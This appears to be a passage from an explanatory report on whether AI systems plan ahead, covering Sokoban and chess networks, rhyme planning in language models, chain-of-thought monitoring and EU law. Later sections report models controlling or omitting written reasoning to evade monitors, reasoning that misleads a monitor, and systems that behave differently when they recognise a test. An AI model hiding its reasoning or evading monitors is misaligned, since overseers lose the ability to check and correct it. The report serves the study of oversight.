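The best all-round network in the study has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. It updates each square's numbers mainly from their current values and those of the neighbouring squares. Three layers do this in turn, and the stack runs three times before each move. Guez and colleagues trained the network by reward alone (*model-free reinforcement learning*). They built in no search procedure and did not give it the rules of the game or a simulator.

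### Behavioural signs of planning

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour because they doubted that a definition should exclude a network that reproduced a planner's choices almost perfectly. They proposed that a planner should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to compute.

The network solved 99% of new levels after a billion steps of training. A network built to simulate future moves with a learned model solved 84%, and one whose structure mirrors a planning algorithm solved 56%. When the researchers trained the network on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, so it had not just memorised solutions. When it was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by 3.5%.

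To test the third sign, the researchers made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, although it gained no new information. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which repeated the training, found that the benefit of pausing appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After that, the benefit grew for hard levels and shrank for medium ones. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network also often pauses without being made to, and that its plan changes faster during these pauses.

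One would expect these results from a planner, but they don't show how the network produces its moves. Extra time might also help a network that needs several rounds to combine many rules of thumb into an answer.

### Reading the plan with probes

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the plan inside a network of the same design. They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. This definition does not depend on whether anyone built a planner into the system.

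Bush and colleagues first guessed how the network might store a plan in its memory. For each square, it could record the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each value would be up, down, left, right or never. They had the network play 3,000 levels, recorded the correct values afterwards, and trained probes to predict them from the network's activations.

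Each probe was deliberately simple. It took the 32 numbers for one square and computed a weighted sum for each of the five answers, using 160 adjustable parameters. A more powerful probe might have succeeded by working out the route itself, which would have revealed little about the network. Probes trained on the board itself instead of the network's activations did far worse. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the probes, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

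"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave it would be accurate but useless. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score that gives all five answers equal weight. The probes on the network's activations were far better than those on the board by this measure too.

### Watching the plan change

With a probe for every square, the researchers could draw the network's plan as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. In some levels, the first route ran into an obstacle, and the arrows shifted to a longer route that worked. In others, the network changed which box it would push to which target.

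The routes grew several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which looks for a route from both ends until the two halves meet. Searching this way can take much less computation. With three choices at every step, a complete search for a ten-step route covers 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while two five-step searches cover 2 × 3⁵, or 486.

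Bush and colleagues also made the network wait for five steps before it could move. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved during the wait, which suggests that the network was refining its plan before acting. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mainly from looking at examples.

### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether the plan affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed it and watched what the network did. For each answer *k*, a probe has a list of weights, *w_k*, and its score for that answer rises with how closely the activations *g* match those weights. The researchers added the weights to the activations:

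$$g'=g+w_k$$

This pushes the network towards representing answer *k* at that square.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. On the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the weights of untrained, random probes. The table shows the success rates on 200 levels of each type.

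| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, but their success varied enormously between sets. A large enough disturbance on the short route may sometimes drive the network off it, whatever the disturbance represents. But the trained probes' weights did much better, especially in the third layer. Drawings of the plan after an intervention also showed arrows along the new route, so the network appeared to take the long route because its plan had changed.

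The timing during training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could decode well were also the ones that benefited from extra thinking time.

### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of the mechanism, using a copy of the network from another training run. They often didn't need probes, because single numbers in the network's memory already stand for planned moves. For example, a high value for "box right" at a square means the network will push a box right from there. Of the 96 numbers in memory for each square, 59 store parts of routes. The researchers call these *path channels*.

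The network builds a route in small steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends each mark by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It prefers straight lines and turns mainly when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the extension. These values spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
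4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Extending a mark correctly requires information about where a box goes when the player pushes it. Taufeeque and colleagues found this information in the network's weights, which shift a mark by one square in the correct direction. They describe it as part of a model of how the game works, which the network learned even though model-free training neither provides nor requires one.

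Several experiments support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some path channels predict the next ten or so moves, and others predict later moves up to the end of the level. The researchers also tried to make the network take a different action. For boxes, they succeeded 86.3% of the time by changing the path channels and 82.5% of the time by using probes. For the player's own moves, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

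They also improved the network by hand. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, it solved a 40 by 40 level. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other separately trained networks.

The internal plan doesn't exactly match the training reward. Each step slightly reduces the network's reward, but the values in the path channels don't include this penalty. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the shorter one connects first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it is another case in which a network's preferences differ from its reward function.

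### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers often use Sokoban, a small puzzle, to study planning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar planning in Leela Chess Zero, which its developers built simply to win at chess. Leela normally combines a network with a search procedure, like AlphaZero. The paper studied the network without the search, which still has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The developers had trained this network on the results of an earlier version's searches, so it had a planner as its teacher.

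The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. They trained a probe to predict the third move from Leela's activations while it was choosing the first. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the third move is Leela's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

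To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying them in the tenth layer, at the square where the third move would end, typically reduced a 50% probability of the right first move to 13%. Copying those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, not counting the square of the first move or the altered square, typically reduced it only to about 37%.

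They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. This is a large effect for one number, since the network has about 1.5 million of them.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela compares alternative lines of play, as a search would, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. When there were two good lines and Cruz altered squares that mattered to one, Leela often switched to the other. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe for the seventh was not very accurate, and the results depended strongly on the type of position. Seven moves, only four of them the player's own, is probably close to the limit of how far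 this network looks ahead.

A network can also find the right move by looking ahead and then choose a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identifies 8,648 puzzles for which Leela's middle layers preferred the right move but its final layer chose another. The signs of look-ahead were still present. Most of the right moves involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safer play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Finding a planning mechanism therefore does not show that it determines what the system does, and testing only behaviour may miss an ability that the network has.

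### Why an agent with many goals needs a model of the world

The Sokoban network learned part of a model of its game without being explicitly trained to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This world model consists of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

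The proof relies on the agent's choices between goals. Suppose an inspector wants to know how likely advertising is to raise the shop's sales on a given day. The shop system must advertise on 100 days, and it has to choose its goal at the start. It can aim for sales to rise on more than *k* of those days, or on at most *k*. A capable system will choose the goal that is more likely to succeed. If, as the inspector raises *k*, the system switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" at about 30, the chance is about 30%. The inspector learns this from the system's choices, without seeing its activations or asking for a prediction.

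The theorem limits the error of such an estimate:

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next situation, and P̂ is the inspector's estimate. The agent can pursue goals with up to *n* subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is 0.3, *n* is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of P. If *n* is 1,001, it is within about 2 points. With *n* still at 1,001, the estimate would be within about 6.5 points even if the agent had only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

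Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action. Such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities, because it has to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. This is a theoretical reason to expect that training systems on longer tasks will give them world models, whether or not their developers want that.

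The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can get from any of them to any other, and that the rules never change. The agent must see the whole situation and never act at random. A real shop breaks most of these conditions, since it can go bankrupt and its competitors hide their plans. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment, and to agents that can achieve a narrower set of goals. The estimates are less accurate for agents that act at random, and their failure rate δ must be below one half.

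In a random environment with 20 situations and five actions, Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't fully meet the original conditions because they failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would also satisfy the theorem, because an inspector could work out the same probabilities from its entries. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't show which goal a system would pursue if left alone.

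### What an inspector of the code would miss

The Sokoban network's planner is in its weights, which training produced, so it does not appear in the training code or architecture diagram. A rule that applied only to systems with a search procedure or a world model in their code would therefore not cover this network.

A rule covering systems trained for reward over long episodes would apply to the Sokoban network if 120 steps, the maximum in training, counted as long. But it would not cover Leela, because Leela's developers trained it to reproduce the results of searches.

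The phrase "designed to produce plans" in the 2024 definition might also apply to only one of these two networks, although both learned to look ahead. Guez and colleagues wanted a flexible network that could learn its own way of planning, while Leela's developers wanted one that played strong chess.

### Is it only pattern matching?

The interventions rule out some versions of the objection that these networks only do sophisticated pattern matching. Changing the plan changed the route, which would not happen if the network never used the plan. The results also don't fit a network that reacts to the current board with a fixed reflex, because in the Sokoban experiments the board stayed the same and only the stored plan changed.

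The interventions don't rule out that a network also relies on rules of thumb, as Leela does, since its preference for safe moves can override its look-ahead. They also don't show that a network compares the full consequences of its plans. The Sokoban network erases blocked routes and tends to keep the one that connects first, which is a crude form of evaluation. It is debatable whether this amounts to "expecting" a plan to serve a goal, as the 2024 definition requires.

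The mechanism in Sokoban suggests that a network can plan by matching patterns. Each step applies a simple pattern, such as "extend this route by one square" or "erase it at a wall". Repeated many times, these steps find a route to a target that may be dozens of moves away. Conventional search programs, which are generally accepted as planners, also consist of simple steps.

A stronger objection is that the evidence comes from small, closed environments. The Sokoban network plans within levels of at most 120 steps, and Leela looks ahead about seven moves. Both see the whole board, and the rules never change. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. None of these networks has been shown to pursue outcomes beyond the end of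 the game, which is the behavior that matters most for the argument about resisting control.

The researchers also knew where in the networks to look, because a plan in both games is a series of moves between squares, and the networks keep separate activations for each square. For a shop system built on a language model, an inspector would first have to guess how the model might represent a plan to sell sunscreen in June.

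## How far ahead do language models plan inside the network?

Researchers who look for plans inside language models have mostly studied rhyming poems, because a planned rhyme takes effect at the end of the line, where only a few words would fit. A plan for a shop's summer stock would be harder to find because it could take many forms inside a network.

### Why predicting the next word might call for planning

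A language model writes one token at a time and is first trained only to predict the next one. Suppose it has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The second line must make sense and end with a rhyme for "grab it".

The model could improvise by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, but by then no rhyme may fit. After "His hunger was extremely", for example, neither "rabbit" nor "habit" makes sense. Alternatively, it could choose "rabbit" first and then write words that lead to it.

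Training on prediction encourages this kind of planning to some extent. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the words leading up to it, so a model that can predict the rhyme will also predict those words better.

### The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million units called *features*. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "rabbit". The researchers traced which features contributed to each word, then checked their findings by altering the same features in the real model.

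Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of those seven words. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The same kind of change at any other token had no effect on the last word.

The plan also shaped the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, in a poem about moonlight, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

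This is strong evidence that Claude planned these lines, because changing the plan changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. It is weaker evidence about how often Claude plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They couldn't tell whether Claude had not planned the other poems or their tool had missed the planning.

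### A definition of latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn this kind of evidence into a definition. A language model engages in *latent planning* if its activations contain a representation of a future word or concept that does two things:

1. It causes the model to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later (*forward planning*).
2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned one fit (*backward planning*).

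For example, a model given the text "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin". But this is not latent planning, because the representation doesn't affect the words in between. The model would output "is" next whatever the capital was.

Under this definition, a probe's ability to predict a future word is also not enough to show that the model planned it. For example, a probe could predict the later output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model doesn't need to plan.

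The 2024 definition of a long-term planning agent requires much more than latent planning. A model can do latent planning without comparing alternative plans or having any goal beyond the end of its sentence.

### Results for Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" in order to choose "an".

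All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Another task required models to choose between "is" and "are" before a number they had to calculate. Models below 14 billion parameters could do the sum but still wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

The researchers then changed the features that represented the planned word. Setting them to zero made the larger models less likely to write "an" correctly. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. These two models therefore seem to have a planning mechanism that is often too weakly active to determine the answer.

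Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the middle words of the altered line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did, so there was little sign of backward planning.

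The models mostly wrote the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near its end, they retrieved the rhyming sound from the end of the first line and found a word to match. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active early enough to produce a short phrase such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the largest model they examined rarely planned several tokens ahead.

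Training a model to predict text may create little pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake. As developers use more reinforcement learning, training may therefore create more pressure to plan.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found more widespread planning with a simpler method. It measured the average difference in activations between opening lines with two different rhymes, in 23 open models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Adding this difference at the end of a first line generally changed the rhyme in the second line. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

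To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words led towards it. In a separate task, steering a model towards a different answer also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

The two studies partly conflict. One likely reason is that Maar and colleagues' test counts very local preparation as planning. The words "in the" near the end of a line make "night" easier to guess, even if the model wrote the first five words without planning a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also found such short-range preparation, but they were looking for a plan that shaped the whole line.

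### Information a model has but doesn't use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether models use the information about the coming rhyme that a probe can read at the line break. It examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens earlier. These probes did much better than similar probes on ordinary text, which predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing common words would. The signal at the line break was stronger in larger models.

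The researchers then tried to change the rhyme. In one pair of prompts, the first lines ended with "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt. If the model relied on a plan stored there, it would now tend to rhyme with "fear".

Only Gemma-3-27B did this. At the best layer, the copied activations changed its rhyme 63% of the time (confidence interval 48% to 78%). The effect was close to zero in the other 13 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B. These models used the rhyming word in the first line directly whenever it was needed and made little use of the copy at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, five small components carried almost all the relevant information to the line break.

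Ma and Rui conclude, "Probe signal is not by itself evidence of a planning site." An inspector who relied on probes would have reported a stored plan in several models that didn't use one. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain. That difference also shows that model size alone doesn't determine whether a model stores a plan in this way.

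### Is the whole plan there before the written reasoning starts?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a model's activations already held the full solution, the chain of thought would only be a record of a finished plan.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used probes to look for a plan inside the network on 12 tasks, from general knowledge to mathematics. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. At each point in the reasoning, they used the probes to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

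In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The smaller model worked through the digits one by one. The probe predicted the answer with 51% accuracy after the second-to-last digit, which is chance level, and 97% after the last. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 51% and 94%. Neither model had worked out the answer internally before writing out the count.

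On general-knowledge questions, the probe often detected a sign of the answer within the first few tokens. But its predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond without reasoning, so the probe was probably detecting a rough early estimate.

The models' activations also contained little information about later text. For the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The probe could predict further ahead in tasks with very regular reasoning, such as counting. The probes generally couldn't predict the length of the reasoning, except in tasks where the length of the question indicated it.

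These results are good evidence against a detailed script for the reasoning, but weaker evidence against a looser kind of plan. Someone who intends to count the digits one at a time has a plan for solving the problem but won't know the answer until the end. A probe for the answer would not detect that plan.

### How many steps can a model plan without writing?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much planning a model can do before it writes anything. They used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central point. The model received a list of connections and the end of one branch, and had to name the first point on that branch immediately. The branches look alike from the centre, so the model has to work out which first point leads to the given end, and this takes more steps when the branches are longer.

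Each model trained on branches of only one length and received feedback only on its final answer, so one that traced four steps correctly but missed the fifth got no credit for the first four. The table shows the longest branches on which models did detectably better than guessing, which is a lower standard than solving them reliably.

| Model and conditions | Most steps |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
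| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested on longer branches than they had trained on | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the route | 20, the most tested |

GPT-4o planned only two steps further than the small transformer, despite being far larger. Larger models were better at handling many branches, but not much better at handling long ones. Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, although some models trained on shorter problems could later solve six-step ones.

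This suggests that models have more trouble discovering the strategy than carrying it out. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite a supporting experiment by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to plan at least 15 steps almost perfectly without writing out the steps. The transformers could learn the short problems first, then repeat the same operation more times for the long ones.

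The ceiling therefore depends on the kind of training used as much as on the models. Ordinary training data contain easy and hard versions of many problems, so a developer could provide a similar curriculum unintentionally. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also point out that real problems often contain clues that make a strategy easier to find than in a star graph.

### Tokens and steps are not days

The poetry experiments measure planning in tokens, and the graph experiment measures it in steps of reasoning. Neither can be converted into days. Reasoning that "sunscreen sells in summer, so buy it while it is cheap" takes about two steps, but the profit arrives three months later. A model that can reason through only five steps without writing them down could therefore still choose an action for its effect next year. Tracing a seven-step branch of the graph takes more planning but involves no future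 event.

A shop system also doesn't need to hold a plan in its activations from March to June, because it can work out the same plan again each day if it has a stable goal and sees similar figures every morning. These experiments therefore don't establish an upper limit on a system's objective horizon.

They do suggest a limit on how complicated an unwritten plan can be. A plan for the shop might involve four suppliers, a bank loan, a delivery schedule and an advertising campaign, all depending on one another. Current models would probably have to write down much of such a plan.

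### Plans that a system writes down

Deployed AI systems mostly write out their long-range plans as text, such as a chain of thought, notes or a task list. An inspector can read this text to see which goal the system is working towards, which alternatives it considered and how far ahead it looked.

The inspector can also test whether the text affects what the system does. If the shop system's notes include "sell the sunscreen in June", the inspector could delete that line from a copy of the notes, or change June to April, and see whether the next order changes. This requires control of the scaffold but no access to the network's internals.

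In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe written reasoning as a unique opportunity for AI safety, because people can search it for an intention to misbehave. They warn that this opportunity may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The graph experiment gives some support for monitoring written reasoning, since models that can't plan many steps internally have to write difficult plans down.

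However, written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by giving models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Some later research suggests that this measure is too strict, because a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them.

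### Why written reasoning may become less informative

A model could also change its reasoning text to suit a reader. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, presented models' inability to do this as reassuring, but that reassurance lasted only about six months.

According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would follow instructions to modify its reasoning. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and only used its tools. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial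 decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model that can control its chain of thought doesn't necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone, but the ability makes a harmless-looking chain of thought less reassuring.

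Models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their underlying network predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

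Astra may be part of this trend. Fortune (2026) reports that it is a *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between tokens. The Sokoban network also ran its layers several times before each move. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The graph experiment didn't test Astra, and newer designs may exceed the seven steps it found for GPT-5.4.

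Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that wrote out long reasoning sometimes matched a larger model that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. Computation costs money, so a developer that serves millions of requests has a commercial reason to prefer shorter reasoning.

Reasoning text can even make monitoring worse. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible justification may have misled the monitor, but OpenAI didn't report why it did worse or how many records the comparison used. In other experiments, the reasoning helped monitors find problems.

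Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. This improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for instance because earlier training had shortened it. The method doesn't directly reward a model for disclosing a goal that will affect its behaviour only months later, so it is uncertain how much it would help an inspector find a long-term plan.

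### What a regulator would need to look inside

An inspector needs a model's weights, or a developer willing to run the experiments, to read or change the model's activations. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce the Claude result because Anthropic hasn't released the model. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis could only send prompts to GPT-5.4 because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune it. Access to written reasoning can be restricted too. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, a restriction the institute considered harmful to its evaluations.

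The inspector also needs suitable tools. Maar and colleagues report that training the kind of readable substitute that Anthropic used takes days on a powerful processor, even for a model of modest size. Hanna and Ameisen used existing tools for Qwen-3, and their experiments took about one day on a single high-end processor, but few such tools are publicly available for larger models. The methods of Maar and colleagues and of Ma and Rui need less computation, but they still require access to the model's weights.

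Most importantly, the inspector has to know what to look for. The researchers who studied couplets knew where the planned word would appear and what it would sound like. A shop system's plan for June could be about sunscreen, the bank balance or the owner's password, and no single word in its output would reveal it.

An inspector could adapt Maar and colleagues' method by finding the difference between the system's average activations when June matters to an order and when it doesn't. If adding that difference to the system's activations changed the March order, that would be some evidence that the system was taking June into account. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing hidden goals back from a broad action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, but note that few researchers have tried this.

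### Why finding nothing doesn't show that there is no plan

A search for a plan can fail because there is none, because the plan concerns a goal the inspector didn't consider, or because the tool can't detect it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even in those cases, it captures only a small part of what the model does.

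Suppose, in an invented example, that an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the shop system has a long-term plan. The inspector's tool detects half of such plans and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to 33%:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Repeating the search would help if each attempt had an independent chance of finding the plan, but much less if the tool had no feature for the plan, because every attempt would miss it for the same reason.

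The model must also be planning when the inspector examines its activations. A model that recognises that a shop is a mock-up may have no reason to plan to take control of it, so its activations could be as uninformative as its behaviour. An inspector would have a better chance of finding such a plan in activations recorded during real work, but only the company running the model could record them.

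## What do existing laws and company safety policies measure?

A regulator needs access to a language model to look for a plan inside it. The European Union has had a legal right to such access since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

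The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models mainly according to how much computation was used to train them. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, uses both training computation and the developer's revenue. Neither law sets a threshold for planning horizon or goal-directedness. The closest provision is in a voluntary EU code, which lists "long-horizon planning" as a possible source of danger but doesn't define "long".

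### The shop system under the AI Act

The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions (quoted in the European Commission's answers to frequently asked questions).

This definition mentions both autonomy and objectives but doesn't set a minimum for either. The word "implicit" is useful because it covers a system whose goal nobody wrote down. The 2024 definition of a long-term planning agent is less clear on this point, since it refers to "a given goal". But the Act's definition is meant to separate AI from other software, which is easier than identifying long-term planning agents. The Commission's answers include search and optimisation methods among AI techniques, so a car's navigation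 system might well qualify. When the Commission was preparing the Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

For the rest, most duties depend on what the system is used for. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists some uses that the Act treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit checks, education and law enforcement. The table shows how four changes to the invented shop system would probably affect its treatment.

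| Change to the shop system | Likely effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains it to maximise the year's profit instead of the day's | None |
| It starts answering customers' emails | Customers have to be told that they are dealing with an AI system |
| It starts choosing between job applicants | It becomes a high-risk system, with extra duties from 2 December 2027 |
| It switches to a language model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | The model's developer has to assess and reduce systemic risks |

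The first change is the only one with no legal effect, although it matters most to the argument about resisting control. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight, which would help an inspector find out how the shop system makes decisions. But those duties would apply to it only if it started doing something like recruitment.

### Why the Act counts arithmetic operations

The Act has a class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the current rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic).

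The Act's reasons for its training computation threshold are on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. Systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and training computation was one of the relevant approximations for capability when the Act entered into force. The threshold is therefore a proxy for what a model can do and was not meant to show whether the model plans.

The count includes the operations a developer uses before deployment to make the model more capable, such as those for pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One trains its model only on text, while the other uses a quarter of its operations to reward its model for the yearly profit of simulated shops. Both models exceed the threshold by the same amount, although only the second has been trained on a long-term objective.

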